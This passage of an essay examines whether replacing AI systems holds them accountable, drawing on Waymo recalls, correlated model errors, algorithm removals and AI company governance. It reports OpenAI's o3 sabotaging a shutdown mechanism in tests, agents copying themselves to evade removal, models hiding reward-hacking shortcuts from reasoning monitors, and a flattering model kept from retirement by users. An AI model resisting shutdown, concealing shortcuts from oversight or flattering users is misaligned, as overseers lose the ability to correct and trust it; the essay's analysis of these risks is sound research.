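A second reader worried that an AI system might explain its actions with a plausible story that has no connection to its own computation. A driver who hits a cat can describe what happened, and although memory is partly reconstruction, the description comes from mental processes that did occur. Another reader replied that engineers can replay a self-driving car's data and see whether it detected the cat, and with what confidence. Both readers can be right, because the recordings are evidence whether or not the system can give a true account of its reasons.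 The recordings matter more for Masley's premise, but the company usually holds them.

A 2023 post on the Blog of the APA, a philosophy site, considers someone without access to any recordings. A loan applicant can ask a human adviser for reasons, dispute them, and complain to the adviser's supervisor or a regulator. The post argues that automated decisions make accountability much easier to dodge. Masley agrees that nobody should use computers to dodge accountability, but he doesn't think computers are less accountable than people.

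The hardest case for him came from a reader who described a health insurer that wants to deny as many claims as possible. A doctor asked to do this may refuse, since she could lose her licence, and the request would leave a paper trail. If an AI system decides the claims, the insurer can hide the same aim in the system's training targets. Another comment replied that this is an argument against corporations in general, because a defective car part is often just as hard to trace to one person. That is partly true, but the insurer's case differs because the doctor could refuse. She answers to a licensing body as well as to the insurer, which escapes that check when it replaces her with software that it alone controls.

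### Choosing between machines

An owner who wants a better AI system has advantages that no employer of people has. The board had to wait for a bad winter to judge its manager, but it can give two scheduling systems the same hundred test cases in one afternoon. If the systems succeed as often as the managers in the earlier example, one will get about 80 right and the other about 40, and luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

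Testing on the same cases also removes the problem that misled the football clubs. Both systems are tested in the same weather, so a mild winter doesn't make one look better than the other. The board can run a new system beside the old one before relying on it. If the new one turns out worse, the board can usually switch back, whereas a dismissed manager may have found another job.

The strongest part of Masley's argument is that when somebody finds a fault in an AI system, the developer can correct every copy. One good software update can improve thousands of cars, whereas dismissing a careless driver does nothing about the next one.

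One difficulty is that past records don't always show what a different decision would have led to. If the old manager repaired a roof in March and it stayed dry, the board can't tell from the records whether it would have leaked if the new system had waited until June. To find out, the board needs a simulation or a cautious trial, and a simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of.

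A mistake also reaches every copy as easily as a correction does. If a company hires a separate manager for each of its hundred buildings, and half of all candidates are competent, it will probably end up with about fifty good managers. If one AI system runs all hundred buildings, either every building will have a good manager or none will. Testing greatly improves the odds that the system is good, but any fault the tests miss will be in every building at once.

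### A threat needs something to lose

The threat of replacement may not deter an AI system as it deters a person. The manager took care of the roofs because the job was worth keeping, and software may not value keeping its job.

The threat of replacement may matter less for an AI system than for a person. The board needed the threat because looking after roofs was a burden to the manager. The work is no burden to a scheduling system, so it has no reason of that kind to do less than it can. It may still do the wrong thing because its training gave it the wrong aim, but then the board needs to select a system with better aims. Unlike Maskin and Tirole's official, an agent that doesn't care about its post also has no reason to pander to keep it.

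The board could try to restore deterrence by commissioning an AI system with a motive to keep its position. That would be risky, because some AI models have acted to prevent their own replacement in tests.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (October 2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues think that societies can give some AI systems legal duties where that is useful, without first settling whether the systems are conscious. In their account, a sanction on an AI system might deter, satisfy people's wish for justice, take a faulty system out of operation, or reform the system through corrective feedback.

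Replacement takes the faulty system out of operation. It doesn't reform that system, though the developer may use what went wrong to train the next one. Some people may feel that justice has been done when the board switches off the software that let the roof rot, but the tenant seems unlikely to get much comfort from it.

On deterrence, Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that AI systems without property have nothing to lose. If the law let them own money, a court could threaten to take it. The threat would work only if the system cared about its money, and a legal right to the money doesn't make it care. Its design or training would have to do that. A system that did care would also have a reason to keep the money out of the court's reach.

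The money could be useful even if it deters nobody. Roman slave owners could give a slave a separate fund for doing business, which limited the owner's liability to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version in which AI agents must have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they do. If the scheduling system had such a fund, the tenant could be paid from it.

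Leibo and colleagues also describe how an AI agent could evade removal. People find it difficult to shed a bad record because they can't easily change their faces, fingerprints and acquaintances, but an AI agent could copy itself, obtain new credentials and carry on. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. This could happen even if the agent has no desire to survive, since its operator may want to keep it running. A board that dismissed one scheduling system and bought another might therefore still be using the old one under a new brand.

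Two proposed remedies try to recreate for AI agents the obstacles that people naturally face when they try to escape a sanction under a new identity. One gives each agent a permanent identity in a register and a deposit that it forfeits for misconduct, and puts any new agents from a sanctioned operator on probation. The other ties each agent to supervisors and an organisation, which bear some of the consequences when it does harm. Both depend on someone noticing that the new agent is the old one. They also make the large assumption that the companies behind the underlying models are already accountable.

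Leibo and colleagues take one of their models from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has caused. The law allows this because a ship's owner is often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Any deterrent effect is on the owner, who may well fear losing the ship.

### Whether the threat moves to the developer

A company that makes an AI system values its sales much as the manager values the job. If customers leave when the system performs badly, the company has a reason to test it carefully before anything goes wrong. The company's engineers could then supply the foresight that a repair does not provide. Masley relies on this when he writes that even minor bad publicity probably costs Waymo a lot of money. When a reader pointed out that Waymo itself is accountable, Masley agreed that the car is not responsible and called it a "very very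 visible beacon" to the people in charge.

That concession gives up part of the argument. If the threat works on the company, the maxim was right that it doesn't work on the computer. The remaining claim is that people can control a computer well enough through its maker, and whether they can depends on how much the maker has to lose.

Masley offers no figures for the cost of bad publicity, and it may not always be high. A manager who is dismissed loses the whole job, but a developer that loses one customer may have thousands left. Suppose that better testing would cost a developer 3 million dollars a year and that each customer is worth 1,000 dollars a year. The testing pays for itself only if it stops at least 3,000 customers from leaving. One angry board won't make much difference to that calculation, but a scandal that all the customers hear about might.

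The people who get hurt are also often not customers. The board, not the tenant who lives under the roof, buys the scheduling system. A passenger may like a driverless taxi because it is cheap and smooth, but the road worker it endangers may never have ordered one. In Fearon's terms, the company has principals who can sanction it, but some of the people who most need protection are not among them.

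The threat of losing customers may do less to discourage faults that customers can't see. In Brazil, mayors who wanted re-election stole less than mayors who could not stand again, but they broke rules that voters were unlikely to notice just as often. A developer has the same reason to deal with visible faults first. It may spend a great deal on stopping its cars from hitting cats, which makes the news, and much less on checking whether a recruitment system rejects people unfairly. Publicity can also lead customers to make a worse choice. If Masley's estimate is even roughly right, passengers who went back to human drivers because a driverless car killed one cat would cause more animals to die.

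So losing customers is a real threat to the developer, and in some markets a strong one. It works best when failures are public, customers care about them, and another supplier is available. When the victims are not customers, someone else, usually a court or a regulator, has to be able to threaten the developer.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo is a favourable case for Masley. It makes the driving system and owns the cars, its failures happen on public roads, and its overall record is good. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by an American insurance institute, in which the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's own figures of 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would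 have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. These figures imply about 185 such crashes, against about 1,025 for human drivers.

Waymo's repairs have been less impressive. In late 2025 its cars repeatedly stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then set off again too early. Waymo changed the software and in December filed a *recall*, which in the United States is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, records that every affected car already had the new software, so nobody had to bring a car in. Waymo considered the fix sufficient and, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

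The Austin school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and The Robot Report notes that five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem. Federal accident investigators at the NTSB opened an investigation into another case in Austin, on 12 January 2026. In November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the fix had worked, because, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had it. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) gives Waymo's response that it had received no school-bus citations since March. If so, the first repair may have failed and later changes may have worked, although citations count only the offences police dealt with.

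This is very nearly the story of Alice's brain operation, though Waymo need not have acted in bad faith. Waymo announced an internal repair that outsiders could not inspect. They found out that something was still wrong because a car passing a school bus is easy to see and the district had a reason to keep count. Nobody would have been counting the errors of a system that screens job applications.

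On 18 May 2026 seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes near San Francisco where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. It recalled 3,871 cars, began updating them on 16 June and finished by 29 June. The cars began returning to freeways before the update was complete. No employer could retrain that many human drivers in two weeks.

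The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the risk, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. From 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway driving across the country, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas.

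On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic, and Waymo had completed the update for it on 6 November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The other concerned the closed freeway lanes, where Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries. At the end of November it still had no fix for them, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

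None of this was replacement in the ordinary sense. The software updates were corrections, like sending a manager on a course. The freeway ban and Waymo's own pauses were restrictions, like taking one building away from a manager who keeps the rest. Waymo's first response to a spring recall over flooding was also a restriction. NHTSA recorded that the company tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps while it worked on a remedy. Whether a software update could be called a replacement depends on what counts as the same system. Waymo's sixth-generation driving system is the clearest candidate for a successor, but the November recalls covered cars with that system as well as the fifth, so replacing the older system with the newer one would apparently have left the fault in place.

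Full replacement would have meant sending passengers back to human drivers. At the rates in the insurance institute's study, that would cause between two and three extra crashes per million miles. But that average can't show how safe the cars are near a road crew. California's restriction makes sense on both counts, because it removes the system from the roads where it keeps making the same mistake and leaves it on other streets. It also gives Californians the benefit that Popper saw in removing a bad government, because the cars stop driving into freeway roadworks whether or not anyone yet understands why they do it.

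It is harder to tell from the year's events whether pressure on the developer is enough. Waymo refused the request from Texas in December 2025, and it stopped freeway driving nationwide after California banned it there, so it seems to respond to power. But it had also restricted freeway driving in May, a day after the cars entered the roadworks and months before the ban, so it doesn't act only when a regulator forces it to. It doesn't seem to have worried much about losing customers. In October, after two of the year's recalls, a Claims Journal headline cited reports that it planned to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. It might have planned to grow faster without the bad publicity, so this is weak evidence either way.

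California's ban addresses the worry about token repairs because Waymo cannot decide for itself that the problem is fixed. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the ban keeps Waymo off the state's freeways until it demonstrates to the department that it has taken effective corrective action. In December 2025, by contrast, the company could declare its own repair sufficient and keep driving past schools.

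## When the power to replace cannot be used

California could keep Waymo's cars off its freeways because the law allowed it and passengers had other ways to travel. Many principals have only the legal authority. Suppose the contract lets the board that owns the flats cancel its scheduling system at any time. The board may still keep a bad system for years if it can't find the source of the fault, if every system on sale has the same fault, if its staff can no longer schedule repairs themselves, or if it needs the supplier more than the supplier needs it.

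The contract formally gives the board the power to sanction that Fearon requires, but an agent has no reason to fear a dismissal that the board can't carry out. Even the modest benefit Popper describes, an end to the damage, requires somebody to remove the ruler. Among people too, someone can have the right to replace a decision-maker without the ability to do so. Company directors, for example, have full authority over their chief executive but are strongly reluctant to use it.

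### What there is to replace

When the board dismissed its manager, everyone knew who had to leave, but with AI agents this can be unclear. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which a householder lets an agent based on Anthropic's Claude model speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends open-source agents to test nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. An agent that identified itself as a particular version of Claude approved the connection, but nobody can say whose agent it was, and the open-source agents no longer exist. The householder could not tell whether dismissing the culprit meant getting rid of one Claude agent, all eighteen,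 or the whole collection of agents.

Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why such agents are hard to count. A swarm of copies may work as one agent or as many. Models from different companies can act together. Updates can gradually replace a system's model, instructions and memory until nothing of the original is left. Some agents exist for minutes and others for years. People can copy a model with or without its instructions and past conversations, which makes it hard to say which copy continues the original. Finally, nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its internal workings, so observers have to infer them from its behaviour, which can mislead.

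The paper distinguishes two tasks that these difficulties obstruct. "Thin" identification links each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into units that each pursue a stable set of goals. Deterrence depends on thick identification. Suppose Anna is always blamed for what her twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets her way, punishing one leaves the other free to carry on for both. Similarly, an agent loses little from the shutdown of one copy if it treats other copies as continuing its work.

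Some experiments suggest that the boundary between one agent and another affects how models behave. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the instructions warned that this was their only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend a kind of self-interested concern to their copies. But the models may have been reacting to more dramatic wording, so the tests are weak evidence about where that boundary lies.

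A board can stop the damage by switching everything off, without knowing which part is at fault. To decide what to install next, it has to find the fault. Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's goals to several sources: the text it learned from, the examples and rewards its developer used to shape its values, further training on tasks with checkable answers, its standing instructions, the user's request, and the surroundings it works in. A fault can enter through any of these, and the board has to replace the part where it entered.

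Suppose the scheduling system keeps putting off work on a leaking roof. The cause may be a single misunderstanding. One running copy of the system, called an *instance*, has been relying on a tenant's message in its memory that says the leak has stopped. The board can easily end that instance and start another, which removes the misunderstanding unless the message is also in the repair records.

Alternatively, the board's own instructions may tell the system to stay under a spending limit each quarter. A new instance will read the same instructions and put off the same roof work, so the board has to rewrite those instructions. Doing so corrects every instance at once.

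The fault may also lie in the model. If training has left it with a tendency to give more weight to the latest message than to an older but more careful inspection, new instructions may help only in the situations they mention. Retraining can remove the tendency from every copy, but it can also introduce new faults, and usually only the developer can do it. If the developer's training methods produce the same tendency in all its models, the board needs a model from a different developer.

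Changing developer doesn't include the cheaper steps, even though it seems the most thorough. A board that buys a rival's system and pastes in its old instructions will keep the spending limit that left the roof leaking, and will have dismissed an agent that was following those instructions. A board that doesn't know the cause can change everything at once, but then it pays for every change, loses whatever was working, and learns little about what went wrong.

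Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form, the "A-corp", that would make some of this counting unnecessary. People would own the A-corp and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its acts would be valid only with a secure digital certificate. The managing agent could pass limited permissions to other agents. Because agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share control only with agents that have the same goals. They expect A-corps whose managers choose the wrong agents to go out of business. Over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent that a court could usefully fine.

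The certificate appeals to a principal because it is one definite thing to take away. An owner who could withdraw it would end the whole group's authority at once, however many agents were in it. But the certificate only identifies the group that acted. If the board gave a new certificate to another group of agents running on the same model with the same instructions, it would probably get the same decisions about roofs.

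### Whether the successor is any different

In the earlier example, replacing a manager after a bad year raised the chance of a good one from 0.5 to 0.6. We assumed there that the newcomer's ability was unrelated to the old manager's.

Suppose instead that the successor has a 0.6 chance of being the same type as the dismissed agent, and is otherwise a fresh draw from the pool. The chance of a good year is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the gain from replacement falls from 0.10 to 0.04. If a good year is worth $100,000 more to the board than a bad one, replacement is worth $10,000 when the successor is always a fresh draw, but only $4,000 here. A handover that costs $6,000 therefore makes sense only in the first case.

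The figure of 0.6 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for systems that schedule repairs. But researchers have measured a related quantity, how often separate language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from picking wrong answers at random. For a second set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

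Two models from the same company made the same mistakes somewhat more often than two from different companies. But accurate models also made more similar mistakes than inaccurate ones, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with another measure of similarity. A board that dismisses a good system over one bad fault may therefore find a similar fault in an equally good replacement.

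These studies used models that are now old, but newer ones also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A prediction based only on how closely the errors of each pair of models were related would have been a little over 2 per cent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 per cent. In a smaller comparison of 15 models on mixed questions, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. (A correlation of 1 means that two models always fail together, and 0 that their failures are unrelated.) On harder questions the figures were 0.40 and 0.38, so changing developer would have done very little to reduce the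 correlation.

Forecasting gives an even higher figure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the answers to 568 questions from a forecasting website, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. Spiro's conclusion that the three work almost like a single forecaster therefore goes too far. Spiro reports typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from other research and may involve questions that were easier or harder to predict.

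Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object more generally that two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When they reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models even looked slightly less alike than chance would predict. But this method can hide real similarity, because if researchers compare only models that share a blind spot, every question in the blind spot looks hard. When Jo and colleagues compared only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, but the similarity reappeared when they added models from other companies. The data can't show whether models fail together because the questions are hard or because the models share a blind spot.

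If every AI system misjudges a roof, replacing one system with another won't prevent the leak, whether the cause is their shared training or the difficulty of the case. The cause matters when the board considers replacing the system with a person. A person might see a problem that the systems miss because of their training, but would probably miss it too if the case is simply hard.

Some models are still much better than others. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. But the best model answered 90.5 per cent correctly and the worst only 57.7 per cent, so anyone using the worst could gain a lot by replacing it. There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, and some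 of those were poor tests. One depended on a document that the models had not received, and another was ambiguous.

For most mistakes, some other model would have been right, but it is hard to know which one in advance. In Chen's mixed questions, the best model was right 92 per cent of the time, and at least one of the 15 was right 97 per cent of the time. Chen tried several programs that chose a model for each question, but they were hardly more accurate than always using the best one. The board has an easier task, because it already knows which roof its system misjudged and can test other systems on that case. Passing that test shows only that a successor would have avoided the last disaster, so the board should also test it on different roofs.

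When many organisations make the same choice, one of them can replace its system without changing much for the public. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about three in a thousand if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuited to the job, and good judges should agree about them. But an applicant whom the models wrongly ranked low would gain little if one firm replaced its model.

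### When too much depends on the agent

A board may be unable to stop using a system even after it has found the fault and a better replacement. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. Most of the algorithms were in use before the recent spread of AI agents. In 24 cases, at least one organisation had abandoned the algorithm. They chose cases with good public records, so that figure is not an estimate of how often such campaigns succeed, but the cases show why some removals took days and others years.

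The fastest removals involved standalone products. Meta took down a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, within three days. The US National Eating Disorders Association had a chatbot called Tessa, released in February 2022. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice on counting calories and losing weight, which could trigger an eating disorder. An executive first accused her of lying, but two days after the post the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. Removing the chatbot was easy, but the association had recently dismissed the helpline staff who could have taken over from it, because it had planned to direct people to Tessa instead.

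In Arkansas, an algorithm that allocated home care to disabled and elderly people severely cut many people's hours. One of those affected asked the state to turn it off and return to human assessments, but the state took three years to abandon it. Johnson and colleagues describe a "domino effect", in which removing an algorithm forces an organisation to change everything that relies on it. When courts ruled against such algorithms, officials had to rush to create a new process, for instance by training human assessors.

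Dependence only partly explains such delays. The Arkansas officials defended their algorithm until a court stopped them. In a similar case in Idaho, lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before the state settled. Secrecy also caused delay. In February 2017 Pittsburgh began using software to predict where crimes would happen, and the public learned of it only in October 2018. In June 2020 the city said the trial had ended, and the council banned the practice that September. Johnson and colleagues found that algorithms in consumer products were generally abandoned faster than those that organisations used on people who might not know about them.

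An algorithm can also stay in use after a police force drops it, because the force can end only its own contract and the company can still sell to others. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, another program for predicting crime, the company that made it changed its name to Geolitica. In 2023 another police technology company bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and kept versions of the software in use.

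Johnson and colleagues recommend that organisations limit how much depends on an algorithm and budget for a way to work without it. The board could pay one employee to keep scheduling a few buildings by hand. This costs money every year and may look wasteful while the system works well. But it makes replacement possible, and a supplier that knows the board can manage without it has more reason to fix the roofs.

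Customers can obstruct replacement even when the technical work is easy. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some people had grown attached to GPT-4o, which tended to please and agree with them.

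OpenAI then made the successors easier to accept. When it announced a second retirement, the company said that complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a second revolt, partly over the new model's colder personality. This time OpenAI went ahead, removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still build products on it (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT less than a month later.

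The company was always technically able to remove GPT-4o, and it did so once fewer people relied on the model. It is more worrying that some users seem to have wanted to keep the model because it flattered them. Critics had called one version almost sycophantic. Maskin and Tirole describe officials who pander because they want to stay in office, but if people like being flattered, a model that flatters them can be protected from removal even if it has no such wish.

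The US Defense Department depended on Anthropic in a different way. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it refused to drop its restrictions on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies were supposed to stop at once, but the Defense Department had up to six months to phase the models out. The department also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

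A buyer that considers a supplier a security risk would normally want to stop using its products immediately. The department's plan to continue for months suggests that an abrupt end would have been disruptive, probably because the models were already part of its classified work. The department also had other suppliers to turn to, but many buyers in its position would not. The dispute was about what the department could do with the models, not about whether they worked well. A buyer in such a dispute needs a replacement that is as capable as the old system but comes with different terms, and it can't find one by testing for errors.

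### A principal weaker than its agent

In June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Bloomberg that people should not simply trust him, and that it was important that the board could fire him. OpenAI's board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission instead of to investors. On 17 November the board fired him, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

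Within days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman. By 22 November OpenAI had announced an agreement for Altman to return, and three of those four directors left the board.

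The board clearly had the right to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors could decide who held the post, but they could not make the staff stay, and they relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. If nearly everyone had left, the board would have kept its authority over a company with almost no employees.

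This does not prove that the directors were right to fire him or that the employees were wrong to resist. Many staff may have thought the board was making a serious mistake, and some also stood to lose money because a sale of employees' shares was under way. The board made its position worse by explaining so little. In Ferejohn's account, principals may refuse to give reasons for removing an agent, and the directors had no legal duty to give the staff any. But the directors needed the staff to keep working under a new chief executive, and their brief, vague explanation did not persuade the staff to do so.

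The board that owns the flats could end up in a similar position without any letter from the staff. Suppose that over several years its scheduling system takes over the repair records, the dealings with builders and the passwords for the heating. The board can still cancel the contract, but only the system has a record of which builder holds the keys to which boiler room. The board could become afraid to replace the system even if it has no goals of its own and does nothing to resist.

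Anthropic has arranged its voting rights so that most of its investors will never be able to dismiss anyone. In October 2026 the company filed to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, so the other shareholders could not outvote them even if they all voted together.

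The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company, and can do so without losing this control. That control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The public can therefore supply much of the money and bear much of any loss without being able to outvote the founders. An unhappy shareholder can sell, but that does not change who runs the company.

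OpenAI's directors had the authority to remove their chief executive but could not make the removal last. Anthropic's public shareholders will not have that authority. The trust holds it indirectly, through the board, since company boards normally appoint and dismiss chief executives. The trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, so a fall in its price gives them less reason to hesitate over replacing the chief executive. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

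But OpenAI's independent directors held no shares either, and that did not help them when the staff threatened to leave. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, its chief executive and one of its seven founders, they would also need enough of the staff, suppliers and customers to stay. Amodei has led the company since it was founded in 2021, so nobody knows yet whether enough of them would stay.

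## What replacement leaves out: explanation, repair and blame

Suppose nothing prevents replacement. The board can switch off its scheduling system in an afternoon, its staff can cope in the meantime, and the next system handles roof repairs better. The tenant with the broken arm still doesn't know why the repair was delayed, has received no money, and may feel that nobody has admitted doing anything wrong.

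Waldron distinguishes two relationships, *agent accountability* and *forensic accountability*, and Lechterman (2021) applies the distinction to AI in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*. Agent accountability holds between someone who delegates a task and whoever carries it out, on terms the two have agreed. Forensic accountability concerns wrongs, judged by the standards of law or ordinary morality, so a neighbour can demand an answer about noise without having a contract with anyone. An organisation can do well on one and badly on the other, as in research Lechterman cites that describes the World Bank as remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it and remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The power to replace the decision-maker is part of agent accountability, and the board that holds it can use it well without meeting any of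 the tenant's claims.

### How dismissal can hide the cause

A board that dismisses its manager without asking about the roof may repeat the mistake. The manager might have discovered that no builder will come in the autumn because the company pays its builders months late, and the successor would need another wet winter to find that out. The board could ask before it dismisses anyone, but a manager who fears dismissal has a reason to hide whatever would look bad.

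In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared nursing teams in two hospitals and found that teams with better-rated managers recorded more drug errors. The most likely explanation is that nurses on those teams felt safe admitting mistakes. If so, a hospital that dismissed the managers whose teams recorded the most errors would have lost some of its best managers.

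American aviation authorities give up some deterrence to avoid this. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and the regulator normally doesn't fine pilots or suspend their licences for unintentional breaches they report within ten days. The arrangement doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace because of a confusing chart can usually report it and keep flying, and other pilots learn about the problem with the chart.

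Something similar can happen when a company trains an AI model. Developers give models tasks and reward good results, and a model may learn to earn the reward with a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check the reasoning for signs of shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. According to the passage of the report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2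 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. In a comparable run where the penalty was kept from affecting the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. This was one small run, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

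A board could produce the same effect by replacing systems, without training any. Suppose it tries 100 scheduling systems, 40 of them take shortcuts, and the shortcuts show in the written reasoning of 20 of those. If the board rejects those 20, 80 systems are left, of which 20 take shortcuts. The rate has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent, but the board can no longer find any of the remaining shortcuts by reading the systems' reasoning.

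Written reasoning can also mislead when nobody has penalised it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with openly available models that learned to take shortcuts. When the training included a common extra term that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, the model took the shortcut while its reasoning described solving the problem properly. The model probably kept writing honest-sounding text because it had written that way before and the extra term discouraged change.

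### Whether an AI system can give a true account of itself

An agent can also be sincere and still explain its own choice wrongly. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent picked the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

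In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs and handed over the one the person had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they had never made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had.

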